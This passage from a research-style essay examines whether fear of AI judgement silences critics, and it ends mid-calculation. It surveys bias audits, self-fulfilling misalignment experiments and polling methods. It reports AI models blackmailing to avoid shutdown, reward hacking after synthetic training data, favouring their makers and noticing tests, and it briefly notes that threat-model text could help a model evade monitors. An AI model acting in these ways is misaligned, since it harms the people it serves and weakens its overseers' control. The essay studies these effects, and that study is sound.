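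The answers were mixed. Mythos, one of the newer models, consistently condemned the jailbreaks and called them "a real wrong". It was milder about the swearing and approved of the earlier models' compassion toward a user under stress. datawitch concluded that the fear is massively overstated.

One user's archive is weak support for this. The models were answering the person who had written the abuse, who works with them daily and had asked for their opinion, all of which encouraged a forgiving answer. A stranger might have received a harsher verdict. How a model treats a user also matters more than its stated opinion of them, so a more informative test would check whether it writes worse code for a user after finding old abuse in the files, when nobody has asked about it. Swearing at a chatbot in private also differs from criticizing it in public. Anthropic's October 2026 ban on cruelty toward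 Claude still permits criticism, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026) reports.

### Bias against skeptical job applicants

An audit study avoids most of these problems. Researchers submit many sets of matched cases that differ in one feature and compare the results. Mao, Guo and colleagues came close to auditing how AI systems treat their critics in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026). They took 566 real résumés from 24 lines of work and had GPT-4o rewrite each opening paragraph in four ways, so that the applicant trusted AI, was skeptical of it, used it without strong views or didn't mention it. In the skeptical version, the applicant politely and professionally stressed checking AI's work and keeping humans in charge of decisions.

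Seven models then chose between two versions of the same résumé, seeing each pair in both orders. Mao and colleagues scored each contest by taking wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons. For example, a score of 72 for the neutral version means it won about 86% of the time if there were no ties. They also ran contests between different people in the same line of work, giving each person the skeptical paragraph in turn.

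| Model | Neutral over skeptical, same résumé | Neutral over skeptical, different people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16 | 17 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72 | 6 |

Every model preferred the neutral version, but the large scores in the middle column exaggerate the harm, because even a slight preference can decide nearly every comparison between otherwise identical résumés. When the résumés belonged to different people, qualifications usually decided the outcome, and the penalty shrank to a few points for every model except Claude 3 Haiku. A few points could still keep someone from getting a job in a close competition.

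Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet preferred the neutral version to the trusting one, so the models weren't simply favoring praise of AI. Telling GPT-4o to ignore attitudes to AI that were irrelevant to the job didn't help, as its preference for neutral over skeptical applicants rose from 79 to 92.

This preference isn't clearly unfair. An applicant who insists on checking everything by hand is describing how they would work, and an employer might reasonably want someone faster. Mao and colleagues accept that some of the preference could be legitimate, although it also appeared for chefs and fitness workers. The experiment shows that models can mark applicants down for caution about AI, but none of the applicants had published criticism of AI, so we can't tell how models would treat a critic's old blog posts.

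### Bias toward a model's own maker

A model might also favor the company that built it, which would matter to that company's critics. In a preregistered study, Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used other models to grade how favorable each answer was, then estimated how much more favorable each company's models were to their own maker than to others. On a scale from 0 (no favoritism) to 1 (total favoritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favoritism.

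For each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial. This is encouraging, unless newer models are just better at detecting tests. At least 23 answers from two Claude models included a remark that the model might be facing some kind of test, and all of them concerned events more recent than the model's training. One answer suggested that the user might be checking whether the model would accept "fabricated documents that cast Anthropic negatively". A critic who accurately reports a new scandal could get a similar response.

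*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a tweet by an actual critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who argued that language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The models were asked how likely it was that language models would lead to AGI at any company, and only the company tagged in the tweet varied. Two Claude models gave higher probabilities, and so disagreed with Marcus more, when the tweet tagged Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The Claude models' visible reasoning mostly didn't mention the influence, so a critic couldn't detect this kind of bias by reading a single answer. But the question was about the technology, so the results don't show whether the models would mistreat Marcus himself.

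In another of their tests, coding agents graded answers that had all come from one model but were labeled with different models' names. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labeled as Claude's than to those labeled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

This favoritism seems to depend on who the model has been told it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models favored the company and chief executive associated with the identity researchers had assigned them, and some favored a fictitious company when told it had trained them. A model prompted with "you are Claude" could therefore treat Anthropic's critics differently than the same model would in a hiring program that gives it another name.

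### Bias toward AI and AI-written text

Critics could also lose out for reasons unrelated to what they have published. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that eleven models put AI in about 75% of their top-five lists when asked for advice on investments, studies, careers and startups. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the salary the models predicted by about 10%. Trabelsi and colleagues also note earlier findings that models acting as judges favor text written by AI. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that the preference in its title is independent of the candidate's quality. Someone who refuses on principle to use AI may therefore get a lower score for an application written without it, even from a system that knows nothing of their views, and withholding criticism would not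 prevent this.

### An audit that would settle more

A better audit would test the penalty directly by giving a model profiles of an invented person that differ only in what the person has published. The person would have criticized AI in general in one version, the company that made the model in another, and a rival AI company in a third. In comparison versions, the person would have praised AI, criticized a different industry just as harshly, or written about gardening. The criticism of another industry is needed because a model might mark down anyone who complains in public. The same author should write all the versions so that a preference for AI-written text can't affect the result.

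Several models would then respond to each profile in three tests. In the hiring test, they would rate applicants one at a time and also rank them. In the credibility test, they would judge how much to believe the person on an unrelated subject, such as how a car accident happened. In the helpfulness test, they would answer the same tax question or fix the same bug for each person, and graders who hadn't seen the profiles would check the work. The graders should assess effort as well as tone, because in an exploratory test by Betley and colleagues, models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient.

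To isolate a model's loyalty to its maker, researchers can compare two companies' models. Suppose, with invented scores, that a Claude model gives OpenAI's critics 70 and Anthropic's critics 66, while a GPT model gives them 69 and 68:

(70 − 66) − (69 − 68) = 3

Both models score Anthropic's critics lower, perhaps because the posts about Anthropic were less well argued. Subtracting the GPT model's gap from the other model's removes any effect common to both. The remaining 3 points are the two models' combined bias in favor of their own makers.

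Small details of an audit can change its result. Vohra and Ravikiran (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models nearly always recognized an obvious audit, and they declared a tie whenever they compared applications with identical content. They also favored the applicant listed first, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study. An audit of critics should therefore place the criticism among other publications, compare people whose profiles differ in ordinary ways, and swap the order in which they are listed.

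An audit of critics also needs to be large. If a model would normally invite half of all applicants to interview, researchers need about 9,800 profiles of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of two percentage points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Matched pairs reduce that number. This is feasible, since *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used over 24,000 pairs for each of its 14 models. It found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white applicants by about two points, but that the bias reversed in later models. Researchers would also have to repeat an audit of critics with each new generation of models, because a finding of no bias could be out of date a year later.

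Putting an invented person's profile in a prompt simulates a model retrieving information about them. It can't show what a model learned about a name in training, because an invented person doesn't appear in the training data. To test that, researchers could train two copies of an open model, one on data that includes an invented writer's attacks on AI and the other on data that includes the same writer's essays about gardening, and then ask both about the writer.

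To test whether a system would act against its critics, researchers need an agent and a simulated web, because live searches about real people are unreliable. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research his own case, their safety filters often cut the conversation short. Two of his readers traced Claude's refusals to a special string that people had pasted all over the agent's pages to make it stop. In a simulation, researchers could give an agent an ordinary task involving a critic and let it search, send email and publish. They could then count how often it looked up the critic's past writing and how often it used what it found against the critic. The critic should obstruct the agent's task in half of the runs and cooperate in the rest, so that researchers can distinguish punishment for criticism from retaliation for obstruction, which is what Shambaugh met.

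## Separating this fear from other reasons for silence

Critics of AI can also stay quiet because of their employers, company lawyers, or a belief that publishing a warning would make future models more dangerous. A study that attributes all of this silence to fear of being judged by AI will overstate the effect of that fear, perhaps many times over.

### Pressure from companies and governments

The best-documented alternative reason for silence is pressure from AI companies. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. According to the passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, it forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars.

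Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a statement in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. But a threat that large can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. OpenAI then promised to release former staff from the terms. One participant in *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong discussion of the affair, doubted that everybody had received this promise, since anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't say so.

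In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy that protects employees who raise concerns, including about safety. Employees may not trust such policies. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* quotes an insider at an AI company who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using the official channels.

OpenAI has also put pressure on outsiders. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to nonprofits that had criticized it or lobbied for regulation. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a Verge report from that October, counted at least seven recipients. OpenAI wanted one of them, the watchdog group The Midas Project, to hand over all its communications with journalists, among others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said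 the company was gathering evidence for its legal fight with Elon Musk and looking for links between the groups and its competitors. Recipients and legal experts thought the subpoenas looked more like intimidation.

The subpoenas frightened people, whatever OpenAI intended. Nathan Calvin works for Encode, a subpoenaed group with three full-time staff. In a post quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, he called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, but like Yitz, he still spoke out. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the things that have unsettled nonprofit leaders more widely.

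A carelessly worded survey could count fear of an employer as fear of AI. In research by Writer, a company that sells AI software, three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behavior at work because they feared retaliation, according to HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation*. These employees were afraid of their managers, but many of them would probably have said yes if a survey had asked only whether they felt "afraid to criticize AI".

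Fear of governments is harder to separate from fear of AI systems, because officials can use AI to monitor speech. If the police search posts with a language model, writers will expect a machine to read their posts and an official to punish them. Their fear counts as fear of AI judgement only if they expect the system itself to rate critics lower without being told to. Many writers won't know whether they fear the government or the AI's own judgement, and the answer may not affect what they publish.

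### Leaving the open web and sparing the model's feelings

Some people take their writing off the open web because they object to AI companies copying it without permission or payment. Others do it because they expect future AIs to mine their posts for weaknesses, which is the fear described in the LessWrong post about posting on the open internet. Either reason could lead someone who has never criticized AI, such as a gardening writer, to put a blog behind a login.

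When people withdraw from the open web because they object to scraping, it should be fairly easy to recognize, because their harmless posts should disappear along with their critical ones. But critics of AI are probably more likely to object to scraping. If they move to private newsletters, the amount of criticism on the open web will fall even though they write as much as before and aren't afraid.

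Courtesy is another possible cause. A writer who thinks AI models might have feelings could avoid mocking them, as they would avoid mocking a person. There is little evidence that this has removed much criticism. The people who told datawitch that they avoided AI did so out of fear that later models would judge them. Courtesy should also reduce insults more than substantive criticism, since a considerate writer can still report that a model invents legal cases.

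### The argument that warnings about AI make it worse

Safety writers have an unselfish reason for silence, which is that describing AI as dangerous might make models trained on that text behave more dangerously. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment. If the training data is full of stories in which powerful AIs betray people, a model that has learned it is a powerful AI might do the same.

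Models can learn a behavior from descriptions of it, without seeing examples. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a more worrying result that Anthropic published in January 2025. Hu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on synthetic documents. One set stated that Claude often engages in reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task), and another stated that it never does. In the largest model, the first set roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking, and the second reduced it. The larger set had 150 million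 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), or about 112 million words.

In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that training a model to predict blog posts about AIs with bad goals might make it more likely to adopt bad goals. The posts might also help it get around monitoring and control measures. He asked researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale, and he wanted AI companies to apply the best remedies if the effect was real.

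Turner did not ask anyone to stop writing. When a reader worried that people would use the argument against those who warn about AI, he added a notice telling readers to "intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He also doubted that self-censorship could remove enough text to matter among trillions of tokens. But he thought public discussion would do some harm if the effect turned out to be strong and companies did nothing about it.

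*Consider keeping your threat models private* goes further. It advises people to keep a risk private if nobody has discussed it publicly, if it takes special knowledge to notice, or if it would be especially horrific, though it accepts that most discussion of risks should probably stay public. It also mentions that people who study s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) have kept many of their most worrying scenarios private. So at least one group withholds warnings about AI, apparently for reasons other than fear for themselves. The post admits that secrecy would keep the latest ideas from researchers outside the main organizations, and that the private discussion would miss contributions from a larger public.

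### Experiments that changed the training text

Hu and colleagues had added such text in a concentrated dose after a model's original training, so testing Turner's hypothesis required an experiment that mixed it into the original training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. The training data differed between models only in the text about AI.

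One model received the ordinary data. For another, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist removed about 9% of the web text. Two more received the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing high-stakes decisions either misbehaved or behaved well.

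Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, such as one where it could make its successor loyal to itself, and had it choose between a good action and a bad one. They based some scenarios on articles about AI safety and wrote the synthetic documents to match these. To test whether the effects would spread to new situations, they based the rest on textbooks and wrote no documents about them.

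| Training data | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The results fit the hypothesis, since models trained on less text about AI made fewer bad choices. But they give writers little reason to censor themselves. The filter removed ordinary news and neutral discussion as well as warnings, so the 14-point drop in the article scenarios isn't due to the warnings alone. The added stories of bad AIs came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly four million posts of 1,000 words, which is more than any individual writer, and probably any movement of writers, could produce. They raised bad choices by six points in the scenarios they described and did not raise them in the others.

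The effects also changed after post-training, the further training on good and bad answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories of good AIs. The model trained on extra stories of bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior can make it easier to train away. But when they added the stories of bad AIs only near the end of the original training, the increase in bad choices survived post-training, and a writer can't control when in training a model is trained on a post.

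These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and they only chose between two written options without taking any actions. The researchers also trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance, though the drop from 45% to 9% is very unlikely to be.

The evidence from commercial models is less controlled. Claude 4 models were among those that resorted to blackmail in the 2025 shutdown experiments. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that post-training had mostly covered ordinary chat, so when Claude 4 had to act as an agent, it fell back on expectations from its original training. They thought these most likely came from science fiction. Misbehavior was more common when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits this explanation. Training on both documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories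 about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic was blunter in public, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026). The experiments don't establish that, because good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, and nobody trained a copy of Claude without the science fiction. In October, Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented the researchers' preferred hypothesis as a proven cause.

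### Cleaning the data instead of silencing the writers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has often heard this argument because its scenario *AI 2027* describes an AI that turns against its makers. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training matters much more than the text a model first learns from. For example, Claude shares its maker's interest in animal welfare, though most people who write online care less about it. The reply also notes that simple post-training removed nearly all of the reward hacking that Hu and colleagues had induced.

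The trouble with Claude 4 weakens this argument somewhat, because its post-training hadn't prepared it to act as an agent. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern under controlled conditions in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who followed a charter of fair principles. They then gave it 8,192 practice decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the practice decisions with ones that favored profit reduced this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

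Descriptions of AI can guide a model where later training leaves its motives open, but a small amount of later training can override their influence. This should reassure writers about describing misbehavior that companies train against directly. The case for withholding a threat is stronger when companies haven't thought of it. Even then, Baines and colleagues found that general descriptions influenced models less than documents containing examples of the behavior.

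Like Scott Alexander, the AI Futures Project points out that one more text is a tiny part of a model's training data. This is true of nearly all criticism, except detailed material about a particular model. Transformer recounts that, during training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because its training data included transcripts the researchers had published. Researchers who release thousands of such transcripts therefore have a better reason for caution than an essayist who thinks AI companies are reckless.

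Even if text predicting that AI will be evil strongly affects the models trained on it, nobody has to stay quiet, because companies choose what to train on. They could filter out such text, although according to Transformer this works only if they catch roughly 90% of it. They could instead label it, so that the model learns what such stories contain and learns not to imitate them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an earlier system, SafeLM, that marks harmful content with a special token and rewrites unsafe documents into safer ones. Or companies could leave everything in and add stories about good AIs. Tice and colleagues found that this worked better than filtering, but it lowered their models' scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points on average.

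Filtering out everything about AI risk would make a model a poor adviser on the subject. The best candidates for removal are detailed accounts of how people monitor AI systems. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI security, argues that a model without them would have to work out how to evade its overseers, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposed it. Website owners can also help. In response to *Consider keeping your threat models private*, one person proposed changing the software behind LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum so that only logged-in users could read certain posts.

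Anthropic's later results suggest that training can fix the problem without anyone having to stop writing or delete science fiction. Training on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas cut misbehavior across three of Anthropic's tests from 22% to roughly 1%. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, adds that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have not blackmailed anyone in the original test. Some of those models may have been trained on text about that test, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks.

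### What each cause predicts

Researchers can tell some of these causes apart by changing the conditions under which people write, because the causes respond to different things. The baseline in the table is a signed public post that criticizes a model. For each cause, the table shows how changing one condition would be expected to affect how much people hold back.

| Reason for holding back | The author is anonymous | Crawlers can't copy the page, but people can read it | The target is a company, not a model | Only trusted people can read the text |
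|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI judgement | Less | Less | Less, unless the writer expects models to defend their makers | Less |
| Fear of a company or employer | Less | No change | More | Less |
| Fear of a government that uses AI | Less | Less, if officials depend on crawlers | Little change | Less |
| Objection to scraping | No change | Less | No change | Less |
| Fear of future manipulation | Less | Less | No change | Less |
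| Courtesy to models | No change | Less, if the worry is that a model will read it | Less | Less, for the same reason |
| Self-fulfilling misalignment | No change | Less | Usually less | Less |

Making the text private is the least useful change. Almost everyone speaks more freely among friends, so a frank private conversation is no evidence of which fear the speaker had in public. Changing the target reveals fear of companies well, but it can't distinguish fear of a model from courtesy toward it. The results are also hard to interpret when models favor their makers, as Finke and Casper found some do. A writer who knows this might fear Claude's reaction to an attack on Anthropic as much as to an attack on Claude.

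Anonymity separates people who are worried about themselves from people who are worried about the training data or the model. Blocking crawlers separates worries about machines from worries about human readers. Neither is enough alone, but they work well in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers offer 400 similar writers the chance to publish a harsh post about a model, 100 under each set of conditions:

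| | Crawlers can copy it | Crawlers can't copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 40 publish | 55 publish |
| Anonymous | 60 publish | 65 publish |

When crawlers are blocked, 15 more people in every 100 publish under their own names, but only 5 more publish anonymously. The difference, 10 in every 100, is the share who hold back because a machine could connect the post with them. Taking the difference mostly removes the effect of fearing an employer, who can read the page whether or not crawlers are blocked. It also mostly removes the effects of objections to scraping and concern about self-fulfilling misalignment, which don't depend on whether the author is named.

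The 10 still include people who fear manipulation or governments, because both fears involve a machine that identifies who wrote the text. To remove them, researchers could repeat the comparison with an equally harsh post about airlines. If the same calculation gives 2 people for airlines, the remaining 8 are holding back for a reason specific to criticism of AI. That reason is probably fear of AI judgement, provided that the writers don't work for AI companies or depend on them for money. An employee might think that an employer uses AI to look for critics of its products, and none of these subtractions would remove that fear.

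The subtraction also assumes that anonymity alone doesn't persuade nearly everyone to publish. If 98 of 100 people would publish anonymously without crawlers being blocked, blocking them can add at most two more, and the calculation will exaggerate how much depends on the author's name. Writers also have to believe the protections work. They won't feel anonymous if they expect a model to recognize their style, or safe from crawlers if they think crawlers ignore website owners' wishes. Because a login page also reduces the number of human readers, both versions need the same human audience, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than in a study of existing websites.

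### When several causes act on one person

Many critics will have more than one reason to keep quiet, so the effect of removing one fear depends on which others remain. Imagine 60 people who each decide not to publish a critical post. For 10 of them the only cause is fear of AI judgement, for 30 it is fear of an employer, and for 20 either fear would be enough. Removing the fear of AI would then free 10 people to publish. If employers had already credibly promised not to punish anyone, removing it would free 30. Both figures are correct, so a study that reports one should state what else the people it studied were afraid of.

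In other cases, two fears silence someone only in combination. Suppose publishing a post is worth $2 to its author, who expects $1.50 worth of trouble with an employer and $1 worth of trouble with AI systems. The author will stay quiet, but would publish if either fear were removed. A study of fear of employers and a study of fear of AI would each count the post as suppressed by the fear it measured, so adding their results would count the post twice.

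Progress in AI can also make people more afraid of their employers without making them afraid of being judged by AI. When AI makes it easier to search through large amounts of text, an employer is more likely to find an old complaint. If criticism falls after the release of a model that is much better at identifying who wrote a text, fear of employers could be the reason.

### Why people's own explanations are weak evidence

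When asked why they held back, writers will find some reasons easier to admit than others. Fear that a chatbot might take revenge sounds foolish, and even Yitz thought it made no sense, while wanting to protect future models from harmful training data sounds noble and technically informed. A safety researcher with both motives will probably mention the second, and may sincerely believe it. We therefore expect surveys to underestimate fear of AI and overestimate concern about self-fulfilling misalignment, at least among people who know the term.

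People can also overstate their fear of AI. In a group where fear of the basilisk is a running joke, they may claim it for fun, as Tom McGrath perhaps did with his remark about Claude. Others may claim it because they aren't free to give their real reason for silence. Former OpenAI employees under the original agreement couldn't even admit that it existed, so telling a researcher the truth would have put their equity at risk, and it would have been safer to say they feared a future AI.

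People's behavior under different conditions is better evidence of their motives than their explanations are. Someone who keeps a threat private to protect the training data has no reason to post it under a pseudonym on a page that crawlers can copy. If they would post it there, they were mainly protecting themselves. The stated motive also has to fit what was withheld. Concern about training data is a plausible reason to withhold a detailed plan for evading a monitoring system, but a poor reason to withhold a complaint that a chatbot gave bad tax advice.

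## Asking people: polls and indirect questions

Only the writer knows about a post that never went online, so researchers studying withheld criticism will at some point have to ask people about it, however unreliable their explanations are. Pollsters have already asked the public a related question, whether they are polite to chatbots and why.

### Polls about politeness

The most quoted figure comes from a December 2024 survey of 510 Americans and 518 Britons by the publisher Future. *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, an article on Future's website TechRadar, reports that 12% of respondents were polite to AI in case of a robot uprising, but also gives a figure of 18%. The two figures are consistent because they describe different groups. About 51% of the Americans used AI, 67% of those users were polite to it, and 18% of the polite users gave the uprising as their reason. That is 12% of American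 AI users, or about 6% of all the Americans surveyed. The British figures also come to 12% of users, or about 5% of all the Britons surveyed, so the finding depends on the answers of roughly 60 people across both countries.

Other outlets mixed up the groups. Government Technology's *How many people are polite to AI* applied the 12% to polite users alone. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* presented the 18% as the result of an earlier poll and said the fear had since fallen to 12%. Tom's Guide probably misread the 18%, because on that reading its own figures put total politeness at 67% in both polls, while TechRadar reports a rise of three points among Americans.

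All the Americans who said they were polite to AI gave one of two reasons, being nice or fearing an uprising. Future seems to have offered only these two, so anyone who was polite for another reason had to pick one of them.

The largest figure comes from a June 2024 Talker Research poll of 2,000 Americans, 39% of whom thought people's past behavior toward AI would one day be taken into account somehow. "Somehow" could cover anything from an AI that takes revenge to a chatbot that remembers a user's preferences. Talker Research recruited people who take online surveys for small rewards and did not weight their answers to match the population, so the figure may not hold for Americans in general.

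Newer polls by Ipsos and YouGov have better samples, but neither company reported how many people were polite to AI out of fear. Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025) covers a representative sample of 2,189 British adults. Among those who use AI tools, 67% said they were always or sometimes polite. More than a third of all the adults thought politeness made a helpful answer more likely, a motive missing from Future's survey, and 64% disagreed that AI can feel emotion. YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries in the summer of 2025, and 43% said they regularly typed "please" or "thank you", according to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*.

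People may also be less polite than they tell pollsters. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer website, which an AI model had sorted by tone. The model classed 81.5% as blunt and 5.6% as polite. Part of the gap comes from how politeness is defined, because someone who types "please" once a week would count as "sometimes" polite in the Ipsos poll but as blunt in most conversations. The researchers had checked each of the model's classification prompts by hand on only ten conversations. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on what people report about their own manners.

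Even an accurate poll about politeness to chatbots would be weak evidence about whether people withhold public criticism of AI. Typing "please" takes almost no effort and may bring a better answer, whereas withholding an article means giving up something the writer wanted to say. Someone who regularly thanks a chatbot can still publish a harsh review of it. At most, these polls suggest how many people believe AI systems will remember and judge them, and none measures how many people have withheld criticism.

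That belief is also hard to measure because people joke about being polite in case of an uprising. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* describes this as a "running gag", and Tom's Guide called the answers in Future's survey tongue-in-cheek. Jokes distort estimates of rare beliefs far more than estimates of common ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of people sincerely fear a vengeful AI and 5% of everyone else claim to as a joke. About 7% of respondents will then report the fear, most of them joking. If half the population sincerely held the belief, the same rate of joking would add only 2.5 points. Pollsters can estimate the amount of joking by including a claim that almost nobody believes, such as being polite in case the chatbot is haunted, and counting how many people agree with it.

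### Surveys of self-censorship under surveillance

Researchers studying government surveillance have asked people directly about writing they had withheld. In October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures, the writers' association PEN American Center emailed an online survey to 6,570 of its members, and 528 completed it. Of these, 16% had avoided writing or speaking on a particular topic, and another 11% had seriously considered it. More had cut back on social media (28%) or avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails (24%).

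PEN asked members whether they had done these things "because you thought your communications might be monitored" by the government. This wording combines an action with a motive, so a writer who dropped a topic for several reasons may attribute the decision entirely to monitoring. The answers also don't show how many writers dropped topics for other reasons. The question covered "the past year or two", so some of the self-censorship may have happened before the Snowden disclosures.

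Only 8% of the members replied, and about 84 people reported avoiding a topic. If none of the members who didn't reply had avoided one, the true share would be 1.3%, and if all of them had, it would be 93%. Neither extreme is plausible, but PEN's four-point margin of error doesn't account for this uncertainty. PEN did acknowledge that the most worried members may have avoided an online survey about online surveillance, which would make self-censorship look rarer than it is. One writer who did take part wrote, "Even taking this survey makes me feel somewhat nervous." PEN also thought that members with no interest in surveillance may have deleted the email, which would make self-censorship look more common than it is.

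Writers' worry about surveillance was a poor guide to their behavior. Those under 50 tended to be less concerned than older writers, but more of them had avoided a topic or seriously considered it (38%, compared with 23%). Researchers studying fear of AI judgement should therefore ask what people did as well as how they feel. Asking people what others did is no substitute. When PEN asked whether friends or colleagues had avoided a topic, 54% answered "not sure" or "not applicable", and PEN left the results out of its findings.

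PEN later surveyed 772 self-selected writers in 50 countries. The Intercept (2015) reported that writers in liberal democracies were nearly as worried about government surveillance as those in countries with long histories of internal spying. The real gap could be wider, because writers under repressive governments have more reason to hide their worries from an online survey.

The Pew Research Center drew a smaller but much better sample. *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Rainie and Madden, 2015) reports the answers of 475 adults from a panel that recruits people at random and provides internet access to those who lack it, with a margin of error of 5.6 points. Pew asked the 87% who had heard of the surveillance programs whether they had done various things to hide information from the government. Of these, 15% had used social media less often and 13% (about 11% of all adults)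 had avoided certain terms in online communications.

Pew also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. One person had stopped joking about anything "that could be taken as a threat", which is clearly self-censorship. Another had adopted stronger passwords since hearing about the programs, but did so because of hacks at retailers, which shows that a change that follows a news story may have nothing to do with it. A third had changed nothing, "at least consciously", which fits Penney's view that people can conform without noticing.

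Both surveys depend on memory and honesty. People forget times when they decided not to post something, and someone who opposes surveillance may exaggerate its effects as a protest. Exaggeration is a particular concern with PEN's members, 66% of whom disapproved of the government's data collection, compared with 44% of the public. Critics of AI companies could have the same motive for claiming that AI has silenced them. Records of behavior, such as the Wikipedia traffic data that showed a fall in reading about terrorism after Snowden's disclosures, don't depend on what people remember or choose to report.

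### How a list experiment works

People who are embarrassed by their fear of a chatbot may deny it when a pollster asks. A list experiment lets them admit it without revealing themselves. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) traces the method to 1984, when it was called the item count technique. It works like this:

1. Researchers randomly split the respondents into two groups.
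2. They show the first group four ordinary statements about the past year, such as "I corrected a mistake in something I had published" and "I wrote a public post about sport".
3. They show the second group the same four statements and a fifth: "I left criticism of AI unpublished because an AI system might read it and treat me worse."
4. Each respondent reports how many of the statements are true, but not which ones.
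5. The researchers subtract the first group's average from the second group's.

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should count about the same number of ordinary statements. Any extra in the second group must come from the fifth statement. For example, if the averages were 1.90 and 2.02, the difference of 0.12 would mean that about 12% of people have left such criticism unpublished. *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023) did the same subtraction with real averages of 1.40 and 1.86, and estimated that 46% of the sample had at some time intended to break up with their partner.

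An answer of "two" doesn't reveal which two statements are true, so neither the researchers nor an AI system with the complete data could identify the people who held back. But the method needs far more respondents than a direct question does, because differences in the ordinary statements add noise. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the answers have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference is

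√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045

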